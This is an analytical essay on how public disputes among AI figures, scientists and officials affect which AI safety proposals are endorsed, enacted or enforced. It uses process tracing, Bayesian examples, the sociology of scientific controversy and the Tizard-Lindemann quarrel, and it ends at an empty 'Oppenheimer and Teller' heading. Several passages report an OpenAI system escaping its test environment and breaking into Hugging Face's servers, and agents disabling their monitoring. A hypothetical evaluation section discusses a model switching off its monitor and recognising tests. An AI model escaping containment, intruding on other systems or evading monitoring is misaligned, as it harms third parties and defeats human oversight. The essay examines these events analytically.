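# How disputes among prominent figures shape which AI safety proposals are adopted

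## What it means for a dispute to decide a proposal's fate

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. People who work on it disagree about how large the danger is, how soon it could arrive and who should act. Much of this disagreement is public, and newspapers follow some of the participants closely because they are prize-winning scientists, company founders, billionaires or senior officials.

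The quarrels are often about specific measures. One is a pause or slowdown, meaning an agreed halt to the training of more capable AI models, or a limit on its speed. Others are a duty to test a model before release, evaluation by assessors from outside the company, compulsory reporting of accidents, and a power to veto a release. Five groups do most of the arguing:

- Lab executives run the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are two of them.
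- Senior academics bring scientific rank. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Yann LeCun, warn of human extinction; LeCun thinks such fears misplaced.
- Campaigners organise open letters and lobby governments, as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute does.
- Critics focused on present harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the damage AI does now.
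- Officials write, sign and enforce the rules. In California they include the governor, Gavin Newsom, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta.

Some people belong to two groups at once. Elon Musk, for example, called for a pause in 2023 and started his own AI company the same year.

We have to define adoption before we can check whether the people who win these arguments also get their measures adopted.

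### How far a proposal has got

Few proposals simply succeed or fail. Most get some of the way, and five steps are enough to describe how far:

1. *Endorsed.* Prominent people back the measure in public. A six-month pause got this far in 2023, when an open letter asking for one drew more than 30,000 signatures.
2. *Promised.* Someone with the power to act commits to it. OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says the company has not done so, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.
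3. *Carried out.* The measure actually happens, whether or not a law demands it. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators then made the details public.
4. *Made law.* California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.
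5. *Enforced.* A court or agency compels a company to comply, or punishes it for failing to. A fine for an unreported incident would be a simple case.

Real examples of the fifth step are hard to find. In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model (Fortune, 2026). A violation could have meant millions of dollars in fines, but OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the watchdog's accusation was not itself enforcement. Bonta came closer in November, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and asked a judge to order changes in how the company operates. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the suit as based on public nuisance law, which is much older than SB 53, and the suit remains an attempt until a judge grants the order.

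The scale records how far a proposal gets but not how much of its content survives. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Pho (2026) pointed out in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, a state emergency official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. So a proposal can reach the fourth step with much of its content gone. Researchers who study other AI conflicts run into the same problem. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records the outcome that protesters or plaintiffs sought separately from the outcome they got. For San Francisco's ban on facial recognition software, for instance, it lists the aim as stopping government agencies from using the software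 and the result as "reform".

### What a dispute can change

A dispute decides a proposal's fate if the fate would have been different without it. The dispute can affect whether the proposal moves up the scale. A governor who watches famous scientists contradict each other may conclude that the science is not ready and veto the proposal. Another may reason that if even the experts can't rule out disaster, it is time to act. Because the same dispute could push either way, its intensity is a poor guide to its effect.

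A dispute can also change a proposal's content without affecting whether it passes. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the means to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to an earlier expert report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, so arguments among experts may have shaped the law. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) found that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, and that its backers traded away safety and liability provisions to get it passed. Comparing versions of a text is therefore not enough to tell whether a change came from an expert's objection or a lobbyist's.

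Arguments over who counts as a real expert, which sociologists call boundary-work, also bear directly on who is invited to write the rules. An invitation matters a good deal because the circle is small and its members move between organizations. By the time Singer and colleagues published their guide to carrying out SB 53, one of the guide's writers had gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Another had gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group had gone to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone acted improperly or that a public dispute got them involved. They do suggest that a faction that loses the argument over a bill may still benefit overall if it helps draft the rules.

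A dispute can have any of these effects without reaching closure, the sociologists' term for the end of a controversy. Officials often have to act while experts are still arguing.

### What else could explain the outcome

Four other explanations compete with the dispute in every case.

The most mundane alternative explanation for a proposal's fate is how much it burdens AI labs. A duty to publish a safety plan takes some staff time, while a pause could make a frontier lab lose its lead. If light requirements pass and heavy ones stall regardless of who supports them, the supporters' fame explains little.

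Commercial interest is hard to identify because companies sometimes want rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. A company might do this out of alarm, or equally because a rule that binds its competitors costs it less than acting alone. Companies' influence also continues after a bill becomes law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how technology firms commented on draft rules from the agency that took over enforcement of California's consumer privacy law, funded white papers and hired former officials. The regulators depended on the firms to explain what the law would do. Privacy is a different subject from catastrophic risk, but the same dependence is likely wherever companies hold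 most of the technical knowledge.

Political timing covers elections, legislative calendars and a leader's political needs at the time. Newsom rejected one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025. The second bill was narrower, but the political timing had also changed, so the two decisions alone don't show which difference mattered.

Safety incidents have the clearest recent record. After the July break-in, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that it was joining 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). The lawsuit followed in November, and Bonta's stated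 grounds included the break-in and OpenAI's own reports of agents that had disabled their monitoring. A feud between famous scientists seems to add nothing to the explanation of these events.

These explanations can also work together. Zaks (2017) argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science. For example, an accident might force a legislature to act, while a dispute among experts determines which of the already proposed bills it takes up.

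### Testing a claim about a single case

We can't observe how California's 2025 legislative session would have gone if the experts had agreed, and there are too few AI safety laws for statistics to be much use. Political scientists in this position use process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation would have left in the one case they have, then looking for it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts this evidence into four tests according to what can be concluded from finding it or not finding it. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern the claim that a professor's public attack led legislators to cut a clause from a bill.

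| Test | Example of the trace | If it turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A newspaper calls the professor influential | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
| Hoop | The drafters knew of the attack before they cut the clause | The claim stays in the running | The claim is out |
| Smoking gun | A drafter's note gives the attack as the reason for the cut | Strong support | The claim weakens but survives |
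| Doubly decisive | A full record shows the attack prompting the cut and no other pressure at work | The claim stands and its rivals fall | The claim is out |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, so hoops and smoking guns are the most useful kinds. A hoop is a trace that must be present if the claim is true, so it is mainly useful for ruling claims out, and a simple timeline often supplies one. A smoking gun would nearly prove the claim, but its absence is weaker evidence than a missing hoop, since drafters seldom write down why they cut things.

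Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, turn process tracing into a checklist, most of which comes before examining any evidence. The researcher names the main explanation and at least one rival, draws up a timeline, marks each point where someone could have chosen differently, and asks what would have happened if they had. If no other outcome was plausible, there was no real choice to explain. For example, if a governor was certain to veto a bill for budget reasons, even a bitter dispute over the bill could not have decided its fate.

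These tests are less conclusive than they sound. In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) took back his earlier description of passing a hoop test as "necessary" and passing a smoking-gun test as "sufficient". Some evidence is always out of reach, records contain errors, and there may be a better explanation that nobody has thought of. He proposed using each trace to raise or lower the probability of an explanation through Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

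### A worked example

In the example of the professor and the missing clause, suppose the clause would have made AI companies pay for outside testing. Claim D is that the drafters cut it because of the dispute, in which the professor had called such tests worthless. Claim L is that they cut it because companies lobbied against the cost. Assume for the moment that exactly one of these claims is true. An observer who knows why drafters usually cut such clauses thinks L is three times as likely as D, so the prior odds of D against L are 1 to 3, which gives D a probability of 25 percent.

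Then a drafter's note turns up, written the day after the professor testified, that gives the attack as the reason for the cut. The observer puts the chance of finding such a note at 40 percent if D is true and 10 percent if L is true. In its odds form, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two chances, the likelihood ratio:

P(D | note) / P(L | note) = P(D) / P(L) × P(note | D) / P(note | L) = 1/3 × 0.40/0.10 = 4/3

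Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or about 57 percent. Finding the note has more than doubled the probability of D, but it is still close to 50 percent. If a search had found no note, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.60/0.90, and the probability of D would have fallen only to 18 percent. This is expected of a smoking gun, which raises the probability more when it is found than its absence lowers it.

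It is a weak smoking gun, though. Bennett's own illustration of the test also has a likelihood ratio of 4, which Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider too weak for the name. They measure evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, and they would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000.

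Next, the professor tells an interviewer that the testimony killed the clause. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the person's statement, rather than what it asserts, as the evidence, and asking how likely the person was to make it under each explanation. People with a reputation for influence have reason to claim it under either one. If the professor was 80 percent likely to say this under D and 60 percent likely under L, the likelihood ratio is 4/3, and the probability of D rises to 64 percent.

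Finally, an older draft surfaces, dated before the hearing, and it already lacks the clause. If D were true, such a draft would be unlikely to turn up unless the file was misdated, so its probability is perhaps 5 percent under D, compared with 50 percent under L. This evidence outweighs the written note and the personal account combined, reducing the odds of D by a factor of ten and leaving its probability at about 15 percent.

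The choice of rival explanations matters as much as the numbers. Suppose the drafters gave in to the lobbyists and then looked for a respected scientist to cite as cover. The note is about as likely on that explanation as it is under D, so the ratio between the two is about 1 and the note gives no reason to prefer either. This is why Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing a claim with specific alternatives instead of simply with its negation. The problem is serious in AI disputes because an official who has decided on other grounds can nearly always find a famous person who supports the decision.

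The starting odds are also open to argument. An observer who began at even odds would reach 80 percent from the note alone, and one who began at 1 to 9 would reach 31 percent. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting odds. They concede that any figures put on this kind of evidence are partly arbitrary, and they see more use for the arithmetic in showing where two people disagree, for instance about how often lobbyists get their way or how far to trust the note.

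## What studies of scientific controversy say about how disputes end

Earlier disputes among scientists are one source of starting odds for a calculation like that. Since the late 1960s, sociologists and historians have studied scientific controversies, meaning lasting public disagreements among recognised experts over a fact, a method or a policy. Most of the terms used to describe these disputes come from a handful of their case studies, and each idea is easier to follow alongside the case that prompted it.

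### Gravitational waves and the experimenter's regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, using detectors he had built with a few students. According to American Scientist, most of the physicists who tried to repeat the result couldn't, and when they analysed Weber's experiments they concluded that his electronics were too noisy to detect such waves.

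The sociologist Harry Collins (2011) recalls driving 5,000 miles around North America as a graduate student in 1972 to interview scientists about Joseph Weber's claimed detections of gravitational waves, then going back in 1975 to ask why their views had changed. By then nobody believed in the detections except Weber, who died in 2000 without changing his mind.

Collins thought that failed replications could not explain this on their own. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates the argument, which has three steps:

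1. A delicate experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so a physicist can follow the instructions and still do it badly.
2. The only reliable way to tell whether someone did it well is to see whether it gave the right result.
3. The right result depends on whether there are waves to detect, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

Someone who believes a claimed detection of gravitational radiation can dismiss a detector that finds nothing as badly run, and someone who doubts the claim can dismiss a detector that finds something. Collins called this circularity the experimenter's regress. It doesn't affect every experiment. Collins's book *Changing Order* also covers the TEA laser, which Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists as the book's example of science in a normal phase. People often failed to build these lasers, but everyone agreed that a working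 one could burn concrete, so no one argued about whose laser worked.

In Collins's account, the argument over Weber ended partly because of the negative results and partly because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. They had to persuade only the few specialists directly engaged in the technical dispute, the kind of group Collins called a core set.

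Physicists had one way to check a detector without assuming whether gravitational waves were there to be found: they fed it a known electrical pulse and checked whether the pulse registered. Weber accepted this calibration, though he could have prolonged the dispute by objecting that an electrical pulse is a poor substitute for a gravitational wave.

### The same circle in an AI safety test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model will switch off the software that monitors it. They give it 500 tasks in which doing so would help, and it never does. If p is the true failure rate on tasks like these, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^500, which drops below 5 percent once p is more than about 0.6 percent. The company concludes that the model is safe to release.

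An outside critic accepts the arithmetic but objects that the test was flawed, perhaps because the tasks were too easy or because the model recognised them as a test and behaved accordingly. The critic writes harder tasks and gets 12 failures in 100. The company replies that these tasks were too contrived to be evidence about ordinary use. Each side judges the other's test by whether it gave the result that side expected. Running either test again won't help, because both sides already agree on what it would show.

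The obvious way out is to calibrate the company's test. The evaluators deliberately train a second model to switch off monitoring, then check whether the test exposes it. If the test catches the planted fault in 45 of 50 attempts, it becomes harder to call the test weak. But the critic can still make the kind of objection that Weber gave up, and say that a planted fault is easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. The two sides then disagree about how well the planted fault stands in for an accidental one. Calibration doesn't produce a neutral verdict, but it is some progress, since uncommitted observers will find some stand-ins more convincing than others.

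Both sides could agree on a passing score in advance, but the loser can always find a fault in the test afterwards. An accident is harder to dispute. If the released model switches off its monitoring and causes damage, its failure is as obvious as a laser's success when it burns concrete, and nobody needs the test any more. No comparable event could show that the model is safe, because months without an accident are also what one would expect from a dangerous model that hasn't yet had the opportunity to cause harm.

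### Five kinds of closure

A controversy can reach closure, or end, without anyone having found the truth. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp makes this point in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), a chapter of the collection *Scientific Controversies*. The collection's editors, Engelhardt and Caplan, chose four public disputes: whether the supposed cancer drug Laetrile works, whether homosexuality is a disease, how to set workplace safety standards, and whether nuclear energy is worth using. Ethical, economic and political interests shaped all four, alongside the facts.

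Beauchamp distinguishes five kinds of closure. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of closure | How the dispute ends | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | One side turns out to have the better evidence and reasoning | Researchers find the flaw that critics had predicted, and the developer concedes |
| Consensus | Nearly everyone comes to agree, for good reasons or bad | Most labs stop trusting a test without any decisive study of it |
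| Procedural | Someone with authority applies a rule and decides | A governor vetoes a bill |
| Natural death | People lose interest | Newspapers and funders move on to another subject |
| Negotiation | The parties settle on terms that they can accept | A lab admits outside testers who agree to keep some findings private |

A safety law requires only a procedural or negotiated decision, and the core set of researchers can reach agreement without any law following. Public controversy also varies by place. The National Academies observe in *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) that climate change is controversial in the United States but not in Europe, while the reverse is true of genetically modified organisms. Europeans and Americans have access to the same research, so something else must account for the difference.

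*The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* uses networks of citations between papers to measure scientific consensus separately from the politics. As scientists reach a consensus, the divisions between rival groups of papers matter less to the shape of the whole network. The method has been tried on questions that are now settled, such as whether cancer is caused by smoking, which it is, or by coffee, which it isn't. It would probably work less well for AI safety, where much of the argument takes place in blog posts, interviews and legislative hearings.

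### Deciding who counts as a scientist

A dispute is easier to close if some participants' views are disregarded. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to the public by contrasting it with something else. Their description of science changes depending on what they contrast it with.

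Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist in Victorian London who wanted more public support for research. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observable facts when the clergy were the obstacle. Engineers were also an obstacle, because many people believed they had produced the Industrial Revolution without scientists' help, so he contrasted their work with science that was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Tyndall emphasized whichever aspect of science was useful, but Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, since science is both practical and theoretical.

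Gieryn identifies three occasions for boundary-work:

- *Expanding into someone else's territory.* Tyndall's campaign is the example.
- *Keeping rivals out.* In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leader, George Combe, told audiences to check this for themselves. The anatomists' side answered that only trained people could judge, and they won. Combe failed to get a university chair, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely gave phrenology a hearing.
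- *Avoiding outside control.* In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because it feared that the Soviet military was benefiting. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that university research was too basic to be much of a leak. The same report argued for more support on the grounds that basic research was vital to American technology.

Boundary-work can also fail. Tyndall spent years advising the government on how to light its lighthouses, and officials followed the engineers instead, who already held high positions. Gieryn, in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, later argued that science's credibility is decided largely after claims leave the laboratory, in places such as courtrooms and boardrooms. (Credibility here means an audience's readiness to accept a claim because of who makes it.)

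People on both sides of the argument about AI risk do boundary-work. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects the words sceptics have used for worries about AI, including "pseudoscientific", "crypto-religious" and "alarmism". Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, responds with his own label, "AI risk denier", modelled on climate change denial. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in another survey titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptics' arguments by the type of mistaken thinking each supposedly involves.

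I don't think the climate comparison holds up well. Yampolskiy defines scepticism as doubt about the consensus of the AI safety community, but many people join that community because they already worry about AI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement in a field that people enter for many different reasons.

### Fame, credit and getting a hearing

Boundary-work determines who may speak, but people still pay more attention to some speakers than to others. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that they got too much credit. Their testimony is fairly credible because they had benefited from the injustice they described. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, most of the credit goes to the famous one. Merton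 named the effect after a line in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given".

Merton's second point was about attention. Scientists can't read everything, so they use names as a guide. In one study that Merton cites, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' behaviour in selecting articles. Another scored how visible physicists were to their colleagues:

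| Physicist's highest honour | Visibility score |
|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 85 |
| Membership of the National Academy of Sciences | 72 |
| A less prestigious award | 38 |
| None | 17 |

These scores can't separate fame from merit, since prizewinners have often done better work. Merton thought that following famous names could even help science by getting important results noticed quickly. It becomes a problem when reviewers rely on the name instead of assessing the work. A British Association committee once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning that he wrote it. Merton admitted that the evidence on how often this happened was mostly anecdote and gossip, but researchers have since run experiments on author fame.

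The case of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, suggests that fame can help get an idea tested but does not guarantee its adoption. Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer or relieve its symptoms. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, who study scientific controversies, credit Pauling's prestige and connections with forcing the medical profession to take the idea seriously enough to test it. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, published in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative.

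Martin and Richards argue that the trials didn't test Pauling's specific claims, and that the profession used its power to block further trials. A simpler explanation is that two negative trials were a good reason not to run more. On either account, Pauling's fame got vitamin C serious consideration but did not make it a standard treatment.

### Credibility without credentials

AIDS activists in the United States had the opposite problem. They wanted faster access to experimental drugs and trials that more patients could join, but few of them had scientific training. The sociologist Steven Epstein, in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), describes how they gained credibility anyway:

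- They learned the language of virology and statistics, so that researchers found them harder to dismiss.
- They spoke for patients, whom the researchers needed as volunteers.
- They joined ethical arguments to methodological ones. Excluding patients who took other medicines was unfair, they said, and it also produced results that didn't apply to most real patients.
- They took sides in an argument that statisticians were already having, over whether trials should be tidy or should resemble ordinary medical practice.

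Researchers loosened some of the entry rules, and activists won seats on the committees that oversaw federally funded trials. They succeeded partly because they had learned the science and partly because patients had power over the trials. Patients could refuse to enrol, and some who did enrol shared their pills so that everyone would get some of the real drug, which could ruin a trial. AI campaigners have no comparable power over the frontier labs, although the labs' own employees might.

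In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Collins and Robert Evans consider where to set the limit if people without credentials can earn a say. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins, who has spent more than 40 years among gravitational-wave physicists, is a plausible example of someone with interactional expertise.

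Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate, so a patient or a farmer can have it. A celebrated scientist from another field may have neither, in which case Collins and Evans would give that scientist no special standing on a technical question. Vassilis Galanos has studied prestigious commentators on AI with this problem in mind. Collins and Evans leave political questions, such as how much risk to accept, to everyone. But someone has to decide which questions are technical, and that decision again involves boundary-work.

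### Does building AI qualify someone to judge its risks?

Public arguments about AI often rely on a claim to technical expertise. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. This person has built advanced AI systems or invented the methods behind them.
2. Building such systems gives a person knowledge of how they work.
3. That knowledge is the main thing anyone needs to judge how much harm the systems could do.
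4. The person has no bias large enough to cancel out the advantage.
5. Therefore, officials should trust this person's view of AI risk over the views of people who haven't built AI.

The first premise is easy to check. The second is mostly true, though knowing how to train a model doesn't tell the developer everything the model will do, which is why labs test their models after training.

The third premise is much weaker. Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts" on safety, much as an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. The analogy is partly fair, but people who plan emergency exits can learn from a long record of real fires, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. So it is harder to show that safety researchers are the right experts than that developers are the wrong ones. Yampolskiy's claim would also give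 his own field more authority, and Gieryn lists expanding a field's authority as one of the occasions for boundary-work.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne generalizes this worry in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). A trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without the necessary evidence or skills, and Pauling is one of his examples. Many questions belong to several fields. Whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe depends on what the model can do, how secure other computers are, whether the company's staff would notice a problem, and how governments would respond. A machine learning researcher, safety researcher or economist who judges the whole question is trespassing on most of it. Some skills may carry over between fields, but the expert needs to show that they do.

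On the fourth premise, Yampolskiy points out that developers' careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI development continuing. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't always obvious which way it biases them. A lab executive might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up to make the product sound powerful. Safety researchers have interests too, since their funding depends on other people being worried.

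Even if all four premises were true, the argument couldn't settle Hinton and Bengio's disagreement with LeCun over extinction, because all three meet the first premise.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a lay person can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the quality of their answers to each other's arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and appraisals by qualified assessors, their interests and biases, and their track records.

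The number of experts who endorse a claim is less informative than it looks, because they may not have reached their views independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Five independent endorsements multiply the odds that it is true by 2^5, or 32. If four of the experts simply follow the first, the five endorsements together only double the odds. A letter with many signatures could be close to either case.

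Track records would be the best guide, but the most important predictions are the hardest to check. Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction. People can check forecasts of what AI models could do by a certain date, but an expert could be right about those and still be wrong about the danger.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. A developer can speak with great authority about whether a lab could run a particular test in two weeks and what it would cost, but is only one of several people worth consulting about whether society could cope with the model's release.

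### The case for evidence and interests

The main objection to this tradition is that it understates the importance of evidence. Weber's critics had specific reasons to distrust the detectors, such as noisy electronics, which they could notice without a social campaign. Some sociologists thought the historian Thomas Kuhn had shown that scientific values can't produce agreement by themselves, so social factors must produce it. According to *The structure of scientific controversies*, Kuhn always rejected this reading and insisted that epistemic values, meaning standards such as accuracy, help to resolve disputes.

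Gravitational waves eventually provided an awkward example. Much more sensitive detectors recorded a signal on September 14, 2015. Collins at first took it for another false alarm, but within days he had concluded that it was "the real thing", and mainstream physicists accepted the detection.

Collins replies that by 1981 he had given up trying to prove that the physical world is a social construct. He now defends the methodological rule that a sociologist who wants to know how scientists came to believe something shouldn't answer "because it was true", since that answer ends the inquiry too early. He also maintains that data can't settle a question in the short term while some scientists are still prepared to argue.

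This is a reasonable rule for a sociologist, but a method that sets the truth aside at the start can't show that persuasion mattered more than evidence. Anyone asking why an AI safety proposal succeeded has to consider the evidence as a possible explanation. The point about the short term is more useful here, because legislators usually can't wait for the long term before they vote.

A second complaint is that these studies concentrate on persuasion among scientists and neglect money and power. Martin and Richards compare four accounts of why disputes end: one side has better knowledge, has more political and economic resources, is more successful at persuading other scientists, or is backed by a dominant social structure such as a profession. They recommend combining the last three. In their account of adding fluoride to drinking water, for example, dental leaders favoured the measure partly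 because it did not threaten the makers of sugary food. Powerful interests can also prevent a dispute from starting, which leaves no controversy to study.

The combined approach addresses the complaint, but it makes any outcome easy to explain after the fact. Researchers who use it need to trace the process carefully and state in advance what evidence would count against each explanation.

### Four predictions for the AI cases

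1. *Famous supporters will get a proposal endorsed but will do much less to get it carried out or made law.* This is what the Matthew effect and Pauling's experience suggest. It would count against the prediction if costly measures with famous backers regularly became law while equally costly ones without them stalled.
2. *Safety tests will rarely end a dispute by themselves.* Accidents, official decisions and negotiated deals will end more of them. A clear counterexample would be a lab that changed its position because of a test result, with no incident or outside pressure to explain the change.
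3. *Winning the argument over who counts as an expert will affect what a proposal says more than whether it passes.* If this is right, clauses should change after particular people join or leave the group that drafts them. If the drafts look the same whoever is in the room, the prediction is wrong.
4. *Personal rivalry will matter most where a few people can decide, as on a company's board, and least in a legislature.* Conflict over power, credit or trust can change a decision when one person's vote or resignation is enough to tip it. A legislature has many more members, and lobbyists and voters to answer to. The prediction fails if a feud changes the fate of a bill whose cost, industry opposition and political timing stayed the same, or if feuds inside companies leave their safety commitments untouched.

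## Earlier cases in which scientists' quarrels met government decisions

If personal rivalry matters most where only a few people decide, its effects should be visible in British defence policy of the 1930s and 1940s. Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, scientists and former friends, quarrelled over radar and then over the bombing of German cities.

### Tizard and Lindemann

The best-known account of the feud comes from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, Snow (1960) offered it as a parable about societies where "a handful of men in secret" make the most important choices. Snow knew both men but worked from Tizard's papers, and he openly regarded Tizard as the hero.

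The first quarrel concerned air defence. In a 1934 exercise, British fighters intercepted only two in every five attacking planes. In January 1935, the Air Ministry formed a committee under Tizard to look for scientific remedies (Cortes, 2026, *The Strategy of the Boffins*). The engineer Robert Watson-Watt proposed finding aircraft by the radio waves they reflect, and he detected one this way at Daventry on 26 February 1935 (Grant, 2024).

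Lindemann joined the committee that July because Winston Churchill, then a prominent critic of the government's defence policy, insisted on it. According to Snow, Lindemann immediately attacked the priority given to radar. The International Churchill Society says he wanted priority for his own ideas, infra-red detection and aerial mines. In a letter now in Churchill's papers (*Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*), Tizard complained that Lindemann was feeding Churchill "ill-founded criticisms" and that they couldn't go on working together "without continual friction". The committee eventually dissolved itself and re-formed without Lindemann.

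Snow suggested that radar might have failed if Churchill had come to power sooner. The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann* reported that Watson-Watt called this "nonsense" and said Lindemann had supported radar all along. Snow later accepted, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, that Lindemann may have seen radar's importance from the start, but still held that Lindemann nearly wrecked it by putting his own gadgets first.

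The timeline makes "nearly wrecked" hard to believe. Parliament approved £60,000 for the first five radar stations in December 1935, five months after Lindemann arrived, and twenty stations were working by September 1939. Cortes attributes the quick decision to successful demonstrations and to the backing of Hugh Dowding, the senior air force officer who controlled the research money. It is also hard to dispute a technology that people can see working, such as a radar set tracking a plane or a laser burning concrete.

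Lindemann won the second quarrel with Tizard. Snow (1961) recounts in *The Policy Clash* how Churchill became prime minister in 1940 and made Lindemann his scientific adviser, while Tizard lost his position. On 30 March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill a short calculation of what bombing could do to Germany's 58 largest towns, home to 22 million people, and Tizard answered it three weeks later.

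| Step | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs they could carry to Germany | 400,000 | About 200,000 |
| Share landing on built-up areas | One half | One quarter |
| Tons landing on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, at Lindemann's rate of 100 to 200 per ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

Lindemann concluded that the bombing would break the German people's spirit. Tizard replied that the damage would be severe but not decisive, and that Britain might lose the war in other ways while attempting it. He also told the air minister that he didn't "disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy", so the dispute was narrower than Snow's account suggests.

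The government asked a judge, John Singleton, to settle what bombing was likely to achieve. His report was so hedged that almost anyone could quote it in support of their position. Churchill's ministers kept the bombing policy, and Snow said that colleagues called Tizard a defeatist. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), Snow added that a postwar survey found Lindemann's estimates ten times too high. If so, Tizard had also been too optimistic.

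In *Massacre by miscalculation*, Wilkie explains Tizard's defeat partly by noting that Lindemann belonged to Churchill's inner circle and that nobody else able to check the sums had comparable political weight. Wilkie also quotes Snow's remark that Tizard had "nothing so simple and unified" to offer instead.

Historians of the air war doubt that the argument decided much. In a lecture published by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2013), Richard Overy argues that the move to bombing whole cities "long predated" Lindemann's intervention. Air force planners had studied the German raids on Britain and concluded that fire in crowded districts did the most damage. A directive of 9 July 1941 already assigned three-quarters of each month's bombing to working-class and industrial areas. Gray's *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off* likewise describes the move to area bombing as incremental.

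Lindemann's memo could not have caused the policy, because it came more than eight months after the July directive. Langworth complains in *Frederick Lindemann* that critics credit Lindemann with far more influence than he had. Still, his office had contributed to the earlier damage studies, and his memo arrived when the navy wanted the bombers for the war at sea, so it probably helped protect a policy that others had devised.

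Snow ultimately held that no government should tolerate a "scientific overlord", however wise. The Spectator (1962) answered that a leader can't be forced to accept a committee's advice and should sometimes consult a trusted individual instead. Both arguments are about access to the prime minister, which Lindemann had whether or not his calculations were correct.

### Oppenheimer and Teller

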